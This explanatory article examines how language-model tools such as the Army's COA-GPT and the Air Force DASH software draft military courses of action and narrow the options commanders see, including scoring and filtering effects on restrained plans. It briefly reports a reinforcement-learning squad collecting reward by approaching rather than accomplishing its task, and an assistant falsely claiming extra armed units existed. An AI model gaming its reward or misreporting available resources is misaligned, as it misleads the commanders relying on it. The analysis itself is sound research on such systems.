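# How language models draft military courses of action and shape the options commanders see

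## What a course of action is and how it reaches a commander

A course of action is a possible plan for a military mission that a staff writes so a commander can compare it with other plans. In large units, the staff usually studies the mission, drafts several courses of action, tests them and recommends one. Since 2023, armed forces have experimented with using language models for part of this drafting. These are programs that learn from large amounts of text and write text in response to instructions. When a model drafts courses of action, it helps determine which options the commander considers.

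The option set is the set of courses of action that a decision-maker sees, and the recommendation is the one that a staff or a model advises choosing. Escalatory options raise the intensity, scope or stakes of a conflict. Restrained options keep these at their present level or lower them, for instance by waiting, warning, negotiating, withdrawing or using no force.

### One mission and three plans for it

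Suppose a brigade orders one of its battalions, about 600 soldiers, to seize a bridge by six tomorrow morning so that the rest of the brigade can cross the river. An enemy company of 120 holds the bridge. The battalion's staff might write three plans:

- Plan A: attack straight down the road before dawn while artillery pins the defenders.
- Plan B: cross the river in boats after dark, three kilometers upstream, and take the bridge from the far bank.
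- Plan C: stage a noisy false crossing at a ford downstream, wait for the defenders to send troops there, then attack the few who remain.

A real staff would give each plan a sketch map and a statement of who does what, when, where and why. All three plans end with the battalion on the bridge. A fourth, plan D, is to surround the bridge, cut off the defenders' supplies, demand surrender and wait. It might spare lives on both sides, but it has to get through a good deal of staff work before the commander hears of it.

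### The Army's seven steps

The US Army calls its planning method the military decision-making process. An older manual, the U.S. Army's *Staff Organization and Operations*, sets out seven steps: receipt of mission, mission analysis, course of action development, course of action analysis, comparison, approval and orders production. The Army kept the sequence after replacing that manual. The governing text was the U.S. Army's *Planning and Orders Production* (2022) by the time *Military Decision-Making Process* (Kuczynski, 2023), a handbook for staffs learning the method, came out.

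The brigade's order, which the battalion gets at receipt of mission, sets the tightest limits on the list of possible courses of action. It fixes the task, the purpose and the deadline. If it forbids artillery fire near the bridge, plan A is ruled out before the battalion staff meets. If it tells the battalion to consider an upstream crossing, plan B is on the list even if no one on the staff favors it. Time also limits the list. Three officers of the 101st Airborne Division, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, describe a rule that Army units try to use only a third of the available time for their own planning and leave the rest to the units below them. If the deadline is twenty-four hours away, the battalion staff has eight hours to come up with all its options.

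Mission analysis comes next. The staff lists its tasks, the known facts, its assumptions and the limits on what it may do. An assumption can rule out an option without anyone noticing. For example, if the intelligence officer writes that the defenders will fight to the end, a demand for surrender looks pointless and nobody drafts plan D. The commander then approves a mission statement and gives planning guidance, which may name options the staff must develop and others it should leave alone.

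The drafting itself happens during course of action development, when any staff officer can propose an idea and the planners turn the proposals into a handful of drafts. Brender (2025), in *Risk-Decision Methodology*, recommends starting from the threats to the mission and writing down several general ways to counter each. For example, artillery can suppress enemy air defense, or a deception can draw the enemy's attention elsewhere, and each counter develops into a different course of action. Plans A and C differ in much the same way. The staff screens the drafts and briefs the rest to the commander, who can drop one, change it or combine parts of several into a new one. A commander who likes the boats in plan B and the false crossing in plan C can ask for a single plan that uses both.

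In course of action analysis, better known as wargaming, the staff plays through each remaining plan in turns of action, reaction and counteraction, usually with the intelligence officer playing the enemy. Officers fix the weak points they find. They can also reject a plan, for example because it works only if the defenders fall for a deception within an hour.

Comparison is where a recommendation takes shape. A common tool is a table in which the staff ranks each plan on a few criteria, multiplies each rank by a weight and adds up the results, with the lowest total winning. For the bridge it might look like this:

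| | Rank on timing | Rank on casualties | Total, equal weights | Total, timing counts triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Plan B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Plan C | 3 | 2 | 5 | 11 |

With equal weights, the staff recommends plan B. If timing counts double, plans A and B tie, and if it counts triple, the staff recommends plan A. In the method that Brender proposes, the planner chooses the weights, but risks to the mission, such as being late, must always weigh more than risks to the force, such as losing soldiers. Plan D is not in the table, so the staff cannot recommend it under any weights.

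At approval, the staff briefs the commander and recommends a plan. The commander can accept it, pick another, alter one, or reject them all and send the staff back to drafting. If the commander alters a plan heavily or invents one on the spot, the staff should wargame it separately. In orders production, the staff then turns the chosen plan into instructions for the units below. Plans that were written down but not chosen can still be used. Brender points out that they become branch plans, which a unit switches to when circumstances change, and deception plans, which the enemy finds believable because they could have worked.

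Staffs do not always work this way. Brender, a retired Army major who has taught the process, describes staffs that habitually produce the one plan the commander already wants "with two throwaways". He thinks this wastes the process, since doctrine calls for three courses of action to give the commander options. His account is one teacher's observation, not a survey, but Kuczynski's handbook also exists because observers at Army training exercises kept seeing staffs do the process badly. Software that drafts plans may therefore have a somewhat lower standard to meet, since human staffs may give commanders fewer real options than the manual suggests.

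### The five screening criteria

A draft must pass five tests to count as a course of action. The Marine Corps Association's planning chart, *The Marine Corps Planning Process*, defines each test in one line, and Army doctrine uses the same five terms. None of the tests mentions force or restraint, but any of them can rule out a restrained option, depending on how the order is worded and how the staff applies the test.

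A plan is suitable if it accomplishes both the task and the purpose. Plan D may well serve the purpose, since the brigade can cross once the defenders give up, but it fails on the task. The Army defines "seize" as taking possession of an area by using overwhelming force, so a plan to sit and wait does not carry out the order, even if it turns out well. If the officer at brigade headquarters who chose that verb had instead written "isolate", which means sealing the enemy off from support and movement, plan D would be suitable and plan A would look excessive.

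A feasible plan must work with the time, space and resources available. A siege may be too slow to meet the deadline of six in the morning. Negotiation may also need people the battalion does not have, such as interpreters or someone with authority to offer terms.

A plan is acceptable if its expected benefits justify its losses and risks, and this test is the most likely to favor restraint. A staff that expects 80 casualties from plan A can reject it as unacceptable. But waiting is risky too, and a staff that believes enemy reinforcements will arrive by noon can reject plan D on the same grounds. The judgment depends heavily on which losses and risks the staff tries to measure. Brender would have planners list only risks they can count, such as enemy vehicles or kilometers of terrain, and leave out public sentiment and enemy resolve because combat affects them only indirectly. That is reasonable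 for planning an assault, but a warning or a show of patience works mainly by influencing the other side's resolve, so a staff that followed his advice strictly would have no place to record the benefit.

Army planners judge whether plans are distinguishable by looking for differences in features such as the form of maneuver, the use of the reserve and the way a commander groups units. By that standard, three attacks from three directions are three options, but "warn, then wait" and "wait, then warn" will probably look like one, and the staff will merge them.

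A complete plan addresses all the tasks. Attack plans follow a template that every officer has practiced, but plan D raises less familiar questions, such as what happens if the defenders refuse to surrender, who guards them if they accept, and how long the battalion waits before attacking. A staff with eight hours may not have time to answer these questions, in which case the draft is rejected as incomplete.

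This argument is based on the definitions and doesn't measure how often real staffs reject restrained plans on these grounds. The same tests can also rule out aggressive plans, since a reckless attack can fail all of them except the requirement to be different.

### Tactical and strategic options

Plans A, B and C are tactical options, which differ in how to fight a battle that someone has already ordered. Strategic options concern whether to use force and how far to go. If a hostile state masses troops on an ally's border, the strategic options might include a diplomatic protest, sanctions, a naval deployment and air strikes. The choice among them leads, through many layers of command, to a battalion's orders.

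Any discussion of escalation should treat the two kinds separately. If a model offers three ways to attack the bridge, that does not show a bias toward violence, because the order was to seize the bridge. If a model offers a president three sizes of air strike, that is much stronger evidence of such a bias, because nobody had yet decided to strike. A tactical plan can still widen a war, for example by putting artillery shells across a neutral border, even if the battalion did not intend it.

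Most strategic options come from the joint planning process, which US staffs use when several services plan together. It also has seven steps: planning initiation, mission analysis, course of action development, analysis and wargaming, comparison, approval, and development of the plan or order. An operational planning team usually drafts the options. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) describes this team as a temporary group from operations, intelligence, logistics, communications and other parts of a staff. The team can add, merge and delete options as a battalion staff can.

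Here, though, the President and the Secretary of Defense give the guidance and receive the options, which reach them through a combatant commander, the senior officer in charge of US forces in a region or for a particular function. Civilian leaders can send back a set of options and ask for one that is missing, and they can take advice from diplomats who were not on the planning team. They can also change the goal, which a battalion commander cannot do. A restrained option that would be unsuitable if the goal were to "expel the invading force" may be suitable if the goal is to "prevent an invasion".

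One edition of *Joint Planning*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual for this process, added a requirement that combatant commands give the Secretary and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs multiple feasible options for their decisions. It also added a duty to identify operational and strategic risk. Three air strikes of different sizes would meet the first requirement, because it covers only the number and feasibility of the options.

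### Flexible deterrent options

Joint doctrine does put smaller steps on the list, in a category called flexible deterrent options. Planners prepare these in advance and tailor them to a possible crisis, aiming to settle it early and without armed conflict. The options fall into four groups, one for each instrument of national power in US doctrine. Diplomatic options include reducing ties with the other government or preparing to withdraw embassy staff. Informational options include public statements that make US aims plain, and economic options include freezing assets or embargoing goods. Military options include raising the alert level of forces already in the region, flying more surveillance, holding exercises, and moving ships or aircraft closer.

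Preparing options in advance is useful because a staff short of time in a crisis turns to the options it already has. A prepared option to freeze assets is more likely to reach the Secretary than one that someone has to devise during the crisis. Most of the non-military steps belong to other departments, so a military staff can list them but has to rely on the State Department or the Treasury to carry them out.

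Flexible deterrent options are not always restrained. Doctrine counts moving an aircraft carrier toward a hostile coast as a deterrent option, but the move is also escalatory in the sense defined earlier, because it raises the stakes above their present level. The other side may read a move that planners intend to prevent a war as preparation for one. Flexible response options, a related category in doctrine, are replies to an attack or a provocation and can include strikes.

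### What a language model receives, and how drafting differs from choosing

A language model that drafts options usually works from four inputs supplied by its users: instructions (what role to play, how many options to write), documents such as the higher headquarters' order, data on the situation such as unit positions and terrain, and a format for the answer. Officers of the 101st Airborne Division gave one tool their division's order and supporting papers, from which it extracted tasks, limits and deadlines. Another tool took the transcript of a plans officer talking through a defensive operation for twenty minutes and turned it into an order in the Army's format. The officers still developed the courses of action themselves. Other projects use the model to write the courses of action too. One is COA-GPT, the US Army's prototype, which Gallitelli (2025) takes as a case study in *Artificial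 Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*. Each input can shape the set of options before the model starts writing. For example, if the answer format requires an objective to attack, a plan without one cannot be entered.

Drafting options and choosing among them are different tasks, and a model that does one well may do the other badly. Chapa and Cantu use a distinction from research on creativity that also appears in Marine Corps planning publications. Divergent thinking produces new ideas, and convergent thinking sorts them and narrows them toward a solution. Drafting relies mainly on divergent thinking and recommending on convergent thinking, though a staff alternates between them throughout.

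The two jobs also fail differently. When a model recommends the wrong plan from a list, the commander can still see the better plans, although two familiar biases can make the commander less likely to choose them: anchoring, in which the first proposal seen influences all later judgment, and automation bias, the habit of giving a machine's output more weight than the evidence supports. A commander who receives plans A, B and C with a recommendation for A can overrule it and choose B. But if the model leaves out plan D, which might simply be to wait, the commander can order it only if the commander or a staff officer thinks of it unprompted.

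## COA-GPT, the US Army's prototype for writing courses of action

COA-GPT writes courses of action from a description of a mission. The Army Research Laboratory, the US Army's center for fundamental research, built the prototype and was still developing it in 2026. Goecks and Waytowich (2024) published the prompts, the list of commands and the scoring rules with their results in *COA-GPT*, so readers can check which plans the prototype could express, including restrained ones.

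COA-GPT used GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in late 2023, and GPT-4 Vision for the tests that used images. Both models are long out of date, so their scores are now only of historical interest. The format for the plans is of more lasting interest, because a stronger model would also have to use it.

### From mission order to plan

The researchers wrote a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before any request, and did not retrain the model. The prompt gave the model the role of a commander's assistant, listed the commands that units could follow and supplied a template for the answer. It ended with a few lines of doctrine that named six forms of maneuver (including envelopment and infiltration), four offensive tasks and three defensive tasks. One of the defensive tasks was retrograde, an organized movement away from the enemy.

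The user then described the mission, the terrain and the forces. The mission was to move east across a river by several bridges, "destroy all hostile forces" and seize an objective on the far side. Data in JSON, a text format with labeled fields, gave the type and exact position of every unit on both sides, which is more than a real staff would know about its enemy.

The model's output was also in JSON. Each plan had a name, a short overview and one command for every friendly unit. Software drew the plan as arrows on a map, and the user could type comments and get a revised version. A first draft took seconds, and a final plan took a few minutes.

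The prompt also covered the five screening criteria. In the overview, the model had to explain why its own plan was feasible, acceptable, suitable and distinguishable. The fifth criterion, completeness, no longer concerned the mission's tasks and required only that every friendly unit have a command from the list.

### The TigerClaw test

Goecks and Waytowich tested the plans in Operation TigerClaw, a battle scenario run in the commercial strategy game StarCraft II. Sixteen friendly units, nine of them armor, attacked across a river against seventeen enemy units controlled by the game's built-in opponent. Enemy ground forces moved to fixed positions at the three main crossings and fired on anything in range, while an aviation unit flew a set patrol route. The researchers describe no way for the enemy to surrender or pull back, so a demand for surrender would have had no effect.

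The researchers tested COA-GPT with text alone and with an added image, each after zero, one or two rounds of human comments, making six variants. For each variant, they generated five plans and simulated each plan ten times. They compared the results with those of earlier programs that had learned the scenario by trial and error, and with those of a human expert who played it fifteen times.

A side gained 10 points for each unit that advanced over a bridge and 10 for each enemy unit it neutralized. It lost 10 for each unit that retreated over a bridge it had already crossed and 10 for each of its own units that was destroyed.

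Without human comments, the text version had a higher average score than all the earlier programs, one of which had needed 112,000 simulated battles to learn the scenario. The image version roughly matched them. Comments raised the average score and reduced the spread, and the best variant scored 3.4% below the human expert, whose scores varied more. COA-GPT destroyed about as many enemy units as the other programs but lost more of its own. The human expert destroyed the most enemy units and lost the fewest units. Goecks and Waytowich suggest that COA-GPT's losses came from giving each unit a single command at the start, while the other programs could adjust throughout the battle.

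The 3.4% is a rough figure because StarCraft II is mostly deterministic. Ten runs of the same plan have similar outcomes, so fifty runs are closer to five independent results than to fifty.

The test also provides little evidence about sets of options, because the evaluation prompt asked for "a single" course of action each time. The model had to explain why its plan was distinguishable without another plan to compare it with. The researchers measured how well individual plans performed, but did not check whether several plans together would give a commander a real choice.

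The human comments probably made the plans more alike. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers used the same two comments for every plan. The first told both friendly aviation units to engage the enemy aviation unit. The second sent the scout to one bridge and split most of the other units into two groups to advance on the enemy artillery. Goecks and Waytowich attribute the variation in scores to differences among the plans, so a smaller spread suggests that the plans differed less. Similar plans are useful if the commander wants one dependable plan, but less useful if the five plans are supposed to be alternatives.

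### Two commands for sixteen units

The system prompt listed two commands. "Attack-move" sends a unit to a point on the map and has it fight any enemy it meets on the way. "Engage" sends a unit after a particular enemy unit until the battle ends or a new plan replaces the old one.

Neither command makes a unit hold its fire or withdraw without fighting. A model could imitate holding by ordering a unit to attack-move to its current position, and imitate withdrawal by choosing a destination in the rear, but the unit would still attack any enemy it met. The doctrine text includes retrograde, but there is no command to carry it out. The sample answer in the template contains a third command, "move_unit", which is missing from the list. Goecks and Waytowich do not explain it and describe only two commands everywhere else, so it may be left over from an earlier version.

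The format also handles plans with more than one step poorly. Of the battalion's four plans for the bridge, only Plan A, the attack straight down the road, fits fully. Plan B sends the battalion across the river upstream and back along the far bank, but an attack-move command specifies a destination, not a route. Plan C requires waiting until a false crossing has drawn the defenders away, but each unit gets only one command for the whole battle, so it cannot wait. Plan D, the siege, would need an order to hold fire and a way to communicate with the enemy. These limits rule out clever attacks as well as restrained plans, though every plan that remains involves fighting.

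The format in *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues, 2026) leaves more room for restraint because it stores each plan as a chain of actions with an optional branch. A plan can begin with reconnaissance, for instance, and continue with either a strike or a withdrawal depending on what the scouts find. That doesn't make a restrained plan likely, however. The experiments drew plans at random and did not use a language model, so they don't show how often a model would write the withdrawal branch.

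The team also found that the software saved a setting for how a scenario was framed, for example in terms favorable to one side, but never used it when writing plans. They noticed only because a test of the setting's influence came out at exactly zero. A planning staff could likewise enter guidance and wrongly assume that the options reflect it.

### The reply: an attack order and equal commands

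These criticisms may be unfair, because TigerClaw was a tactical test. Its order was to cross the river and destroy the enemy, so a human staff would also have rejected a plan to wait on the west bank. The human expert, too, had only the attack-move and engage commands. Goecks and Waytowich had earlier used a similar method to write disaster response plans, so the approach does not require an enemy.

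This reply is a sound defense of the model. COA-GPT's plans were aggressive because the order and the commands were aggressive, so the plans are not evidence that GPT-4 Turbo was biased toward force.

The comparison with a human player is weaker as a defense of the format. The human gave commands by mouse and keyboard throughout the game and could pull a unit back if it took losses during an attack, while COA-GPT had to commit every unit at the start. The command list also stays the same when the orders change. If a brigade used this version to plan a defense of the west bank, with instructions not to fire first, its only two ways to move a unit would still involve attacking. Adding a "hold fire" command would probably be easy, but someone would first have to notice that it was missing, which is hard to see in a finished plan that has a command for every unit.

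### What the score counts

The scoring rules treat caution much as the command list does. The table works out the points for a single friendly unit.

| What happens to the unit | Points |
|---|---|
| It stays on the west bank and does not fight | 0 |
| It crosses a bridge, then retreats over it | 10 − 10 = 0 |
| It crosses a bridge and the enemy destroys it | 10 − 10 = 0 |
| It crosses, destroys one enemy unit, and the enemy destroys it | 10 + 10 − 10 = 10 |

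The game's scoring penalizes pulling a damaged unit back as much as losing it. A unit that stays might destroy an enemy first, so the scoring favors leaving it in the fight. The game doesn't include later battles, which often give real commanders good reason to withdraw a damaged unit so it can fight again.

These scoring rules did not shape the plans COA-GPT wrote, because the researchers left them out of the prompt. But a staff that used the scores to compare plans would rank the cautious ones lowest.

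A score has more direct influence when a program learns from it. In *AGAMOTTO* (2026), Corbett, at the Army Cyber Institute, trained a simulated squad of about ten soldiers to attack an enemy squad using reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error. The squad earned 5 points for destroying the enemy unit, 0.45 for each enemy killed and 0.002 for each decision that brought it closer. The three highest-scoring versions averaged between 7.75 and 8.66 points per run and killed nobody. Corbett thinks the training settled too early on routes that were good but not the best. The point values may have unintentionally encouraged this. A run lasted up to 5,000 steps, so a squad that made one decision per step and kept moving closer could collect 10 points, about as many as it would get for wiping out ten enemies. A commander who saw only the totals would have thought the plans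 were working.

Gallitelli, an Italian Army major, criticizes numerical scores more broadly. He compares COA-GPT's count of enemy losses to the body count that the US military used to measure progress in Vietnam under Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara. Units exaggerated enemy deaths to please their superiors, and the totals revealed little about the Viet Cong's determination to continue. Gallitelli cites a historical study in which only 2% of American commanders considered the body count an effective measure. He argues that choosing the plan that kills the most enemies in a simulation could likewise mean missing a maneuver through a gap in the enemy's line that avoids unnecessary losses. That plan could also harm civilians or make the army lose its legitimacy without affecting the score.

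The comparison is only partly fair. A computer game counts losses exactly, so the false reporting has no equivalent in COA-GPT. Gallitelli says the danger arises when people consider enemy losses in isolation, and the researchers also counted friendly losses. But he is right that the TigerClaw score, like Brender's list of countable risks, leaves out the enemy's resolve, so a plan earns no points for a warning or a pause.

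He also objects that COA-GPT has a "closed ontology", meaning that it treats its data as a full account of the world, with every unit's position known and every loss worth the same. His proposed successor, COA-GPT 2.0, would give each plan a confidence estimate and a range of risk, and would revise plans during the battle. These changes would not add a command for waiting, but they could still help cautious plans, because a commander who sees how uncertain an attack is may decide to wait for better information.

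Gallitelli expects the technology to reduce the workload of small, mobile headquarters, and he says COA-GPT can write dozens of alternatives when a human staff has time for only two or three. The TigerClaw evaluation did not test that ability, although the US Air Force has since directly compared the output of software and human planners. Dozens of plans built from two attack commands could still all be variations on the same idea.

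### A South Korean design and a British experiment

*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) proposes a South Korean design that would automate the whole planning process, using a kind of AI suited to each step. A language model extracts the tasks from the higher headquarters' order, other software maps the terrain and estimates where the enemy is, and a simulation tests friendly plans against the enemy's most likely plan. The system then recommends a plan based on its probability of success, its expected damage and how reliable those estimates are. It must explain its reasons to commanders, who make the final decision. The paper reports no experiment.

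Park and colleagues write that current AI can "generate all possible CoA options" if it has data on routes, enemy positions and friendly forces. In their example, a battalion must secure a hill and a road. With those inputs, "all possible" can only mean all the ways of sending the available forces along the available routes. The battalion could also demand surrender, but that option would not come from a list of routes. A commander who took the phrase literally might see little reason to ask what was missing. However, the design covers only tactics and the level just above, and Park and colleagues exclude strategy because it involves diplomacy and politics.

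*Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making* (Price, Coutino and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with an assistant for guarding a sensitive site, a joint project of the simulation company CAE and the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. From the start, users could send a drone, a patrol boat, a security guard, an armed unit or an emergency vehicle, and some of the threats were false alarms. The assistant sometimes proposed an unarmed response when one was available, such as sending a guard to help a lost civilian. For a hostile intruder, it suggested sending an armed unit to "engage and neutralise" the threat. The researchers did not count how often the assistant recommended force.

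Users of this assistant saw even fewer options than a commander with a staff. OpenAI's o1 wrote a full plan at the start, which was hidden from users. A second model, o1-mini, turned the plan into a suggested next step, and GPT-4o answered questions. Users had to ask for alternatives, and on average they asked roughly one substantial question per session.

The suggestions did not improve performance. Ten CAE employees without military experience each worked through easy and busy sessions, with and without the assistant. In the busy sessions, they investigated 84% of the fourteen threats on their own and 67% with the assistant, and resolved about 42% either way. Eye tracking showed that participants spent about a fifth of their time looking at the assistant and that much less watching the site, which probably explains the drop. The sample was small, the task was simple and the text display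 was crude, so trained officers with a better interface might do better.

The assistant also invented options. The scenario had one armed unit, but when a user asked whether more were available, the assistant replied that they were. An invented option may be easier to catch than a missing one, since a user who tries to send a second unit will find that it does not exist.

### The 2026 trial and newer models

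In July 2026, the Army took COA-GPT to Project Convergence Capstone 6, a large experimental exercise at Fort Irwin, California. The exercise began on July 17 according to the laboratory, or July 20 according to the U.S. Army's *Army announces Project Convergence-Capstone 6* (2026), and ran until July 29.

The tool had changed a good deal since the StarCraft tests. According to the laboratory's announcement, *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (U.S. Army, 2026), leaders at several levels of command can now draw on a shared map to show the software what they want. Researchers can also swap parts without rebuilding the system, which should make it easy to replace an old model. The map could remove one limit of the 2024 version if the software can turn a drawn line into a route. The announcement does not mention a command to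 hold fire or withdraw. It came out on July 24, during the exercise, and contains no results. Its claim that COA-GPT could cut planning from days or hours to seconds expresses the laboratory's hope. The laboratory next plans to study how such tools change the work of planning staffs.

Breaking Defense (2026) reported on a brigade that gave each staff section a chatbot trained on doctrine and took the chatbots to a training exercise in Louisiana in April. Its commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, said the brigade found several uses for them but did not let them develop courses of action, because language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space". This is one commander's judgment after one exercise. COA-GPT addresses part of the problem by supplying positions as coordinates, but the coordinates don't show what a soldier can see from a given hill.

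Newer models also have trouble with mission analysis, the step before anyone drafts a plan. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero et al., 2026) tested twenty models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, by giving them documents about ten invented crises and asking for a mission analysis of each. Another model graded the answers against 1,257 requirements written by military planners. The best model met 62% of the requirements. No human staff took the test, so it is unclear how people would score.

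Across the main group of sixteen models, about six in ten failed requirements were points the model had left out, and only a few were statements it got wrong. The models met 72% of the requirements about limits on what the force must or may not do, which should help them avoid proposing plans that break the rules. They met only 38% of those about decision points, when a commander must choose between continuing and changing course. A plan to warn the enemy first and attack only if the warning fails depends on such a point, and a model that missed it in the analysis is less likely to write that plan.

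## The US Air Force experiments comparing software and human planners

Army researchers tested COA-GPT in a computer game. The US Air Force has gone further by giving planning software and serving military personnel the same kinds of problems at two-week events in Las Vegas called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Two rounds in 2025 led to claims that software wrote plans 400 times faster than people and that 97% of one program's plans were workable, compared with 48% of the human ones. Both claims rest on figures that officers involved in DASH gave to reporters or in press releases.

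### How a sprint works

Most of the military participants are air battle managers, who direct aircraft and assign them tasks during a fight. They first work through a scenario with their usual tools, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* (2025). Software teams watch them, write programs to help with the same decisions, and test the programs with them in further scenarios. Because the unaided run comes first, practice may explain a little of any improvement.

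Each round focuses on particular steps in an Air Force model that divides command and control into 52 decisions, 13 of them in battle management. DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces* (2025) describes three that follow one another:

- deciding whether an object of interest should become a target
- choosing the best available weapon to destroy it
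- working out all the actions that the operation needs

DASH-1 covered the first step in April 2025, DASH-2 the second in July and DASH-3 the third in September.

A restrained option is most likely to come up at the first step, because by the second someone has already decided to destroy the target. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an official release, defines the first step broadly, as finding which actions are "possible, permissible, and desirable", from targeting to rescue to resupply. At this point, software could propose following an unidentified ship instead of sinking it. The Air Force reported that software tripled the number of valid solutions in DASH-1, but did not report how many of them involved force.

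### DASH-2: ten plans in eight seconds

Six companies and a team of Air Force programmers took part in DASH-2. The scenario was a generic air war between a red side and a blue side, and the task was to plan strikes on specified targets with the aircraft and weapons supplied. A course of action was much smaller than a battalion's plan for taking a bridge. It might combine one weapon on each of two aircraft, a supporting intelligence aircraft and a data link between them.

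Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team that runs the sprints, gave the timings in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The last column shows where "400 times faster" comes from.

| | Total time | Options | Time per option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human staff | about 16 minutes (960 seconds) | 3 | 320 seconds |
| Software | about 8 seconds | 10 | 0.8 seconds |

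The software averaged 0.8 seconds per course of action and the human planners 320, so the software was 400 times faster. A commander waiting for the whole list would notice a smaller difference, since the planners took 960 seconds and the software eight, a ratio of 120. Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the team, gave a much lower figure for the same round in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), where he said recommendations came sixteen times faster. He and the officer who reported the other figures may have been timing different things.

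Some of the software's plans would not have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* (2025), Claude gave the example of a plan that used an infrared weapon in cloudy weather, when its sensor might not find the target. A planner could easily miss that error in a plan that otherwise looks competent. The Air Force was partly responsible, because it had left weather data out of some experiments. Ohlund said the software made errors at about the same rate as people. He added that one company's recommendations were valid about 70% of the time and that a single correction would have raised this above 90%.

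The number of solutions is the most important figure for the option set. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem.

### DASH-3: 97% against 48%

DASH-3 again had six companies and an Air Force team, with military participants from the United States, Canada and Britain. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (2026) describes a course of action in this round as a sequence of actions that fits the commander's intent. The problems were more varied than in DASH-2. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), they included planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft whose home base had been damaged, investigating a strange electromagnetic signal and protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship. Only the airstrike necessarily involves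 an attack. Protecting the ship is a good test of restraint, since it could mean sending an escort, warning other vessels away or firing on whatever approaches. The Air Force did not break the results down by problem.

The software wrote plans in under a minute, while human planners typically took about 19 minutes. Evaluators judged 97% of the best program's plans "viable" and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the human planners' plans.

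Ohlund himself gave Breaking Defense several reasons for caution. The organizers deliberately chose problems outside the participants' normal training and put them under time pressure. One enlisted participant had two years of training and no experience with electronic warfare. The real performance data are classified, so both sides worked with unclassified approximations that were new to the participants. Before the test, both sides received about 20 pages of material, including the commander's intent and tables of how well each missile and jammer worked. People forgot or misremembered some of it under stress, while the best programs retained all of it.

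The winning company had also prepared the material for its software by putting the data into a consistent form, adjusting the spreadsheets and translating the written guidance. The 97% therefore reflects human preparation as well as the program, and a staff in a sudden crisis may not have time for that work. The experiment also compared the best of several programs with typical human performance. Comparing a typical program with typical people would be fairer, but the Air Force has not published that result.

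These objections weaken the comparison but don't invalidate it, because tired people also face unfamiliar problems in real wars. The Air Force also wants help with the kind of planning its battle managers haven't trained for. DASH-3 is decent evidence that well-prepared software can beat people at unfamiliar problems, but it doesn't show that software would beat an experienced staff at a familiar one.

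The experiments also show little about language models in particular. The Air Force has not named the companies or said which of the DASH-2 and DASH-3 programs used language models. Ohlund said that his team saw no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output, in DASH-3, and warned that language models may not know military jargon. His comments suggest that some teams used language models, but not which ones. One company, Raft, has said that the software it demonstrated at the DASH-1 venue included large language models. Conventional search software can also match weapons to targets, so the 6,000 solutions may not have come from a language model.

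### What "viable" measured

Ohlund said the DASH-3 software took into account risk, fuel, time limits, routes and "force packaging", the mix of aircraft and support sent on a mission. Claude's example from DASH-2 adds whether the weapon suits the target and the weather. The published accounts do not include a scoring guide, so it is unclear how much each factor counted or how much risk made a plan fail.

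Viability mostly tests whether a plan is feasible and, to some extent, whether it is acceptable, which are two of the five screening criteria. A strike can pass if the bomber has enough fuel, arrives on time and carries the right weapon, even if the strike would widen the war. A plan to keep watching the target can also pass if the surveillance aircraft can stay in the air. The test is therefore not biased against restraint, but a list of plans can score highly whether or not it includes a restrained option.

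The Air Force has not published how many of the options were truly distinct. Suppose a program can choose among five routes, four weapons, five support packages and three start times. These choices combine into 300 plans, the same number per problem as in DASH-2. Because all 300 destroy the same target, a commander might reasonably count them as five options, one for each route, or even as one.

The Air Force has not published the number of restrained options either. In DASH-2 that number may well have been close to zero because the task was to destroy targets, so we could learn little about the software from it. The DASH-3 count would be much more informative, especially for the drifting ship.

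The third missing figure is how often commanders chose a plan that only the software had proposed. Without it, nobody can tell whether the additional options changed any decisions. The additional options were valuable if commanders often chose them. If commanders nearly always picked a plan that the human staff had also written, the software saved time but did not widen the choice in practice.

### Why thousands of options need a filter

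A battle manager with twenty problems to solve in an hour has three minutes for each. Reading 300 plans in that time would allow 0.6 seconds per plan. At a more realistic ten seconds per plan, one problem would take 50 minutes, so something has to shorten the list before a person sees it.

Better accuracy would not remove the need for a filter. If 97% of 300 plans are viable, a perfect viability check removes nine and leaves 291. The filter must still select from those 291 based on what the commander is supposed to value.

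Suppose an unidentified boat approaches the drifting Navy ship, and the software writes 280 viable ways to attack the boat and 20 viable ways to warn it or block its path. The screen has room for ten. If the software ranks plans by how quickly they remove the threat, all ten may be attacks, and a restrained plan ranked 200th is of little use to a hurried commander. If it instead shows the best plan of each kind, the commander sees an attack, a warning and a blocking move, all drawn from the same 300 plans.

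Battle managers in DASH-2 already received a ranked list of weapons and other capabilities to choose from, according to DefenseScoop, which watched part of the event. Ohlund said the programs could rank their recommendations by the commander's intent and the changing situation. The software often explained its rankings, which helps a user judge the plans at the top but helps less with a plan far down the list, because the user has no particular reason to look for it.

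Filtering can also begin before a full plan exists. In May 2026, the Air Force linked programs for all three steps in an experiment called the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint, or MASH. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) explains that the first program recommended actions against a target. The second ranked the capabilities that could carry out each action, and the third took the ranked pairs of actions and capabilities in order and added the support each pair needed. If the first program omits "warn the boat", the other two can't rank capabilities for that action or add support to it. If the second program ranks a warning low, the third reaches it late.

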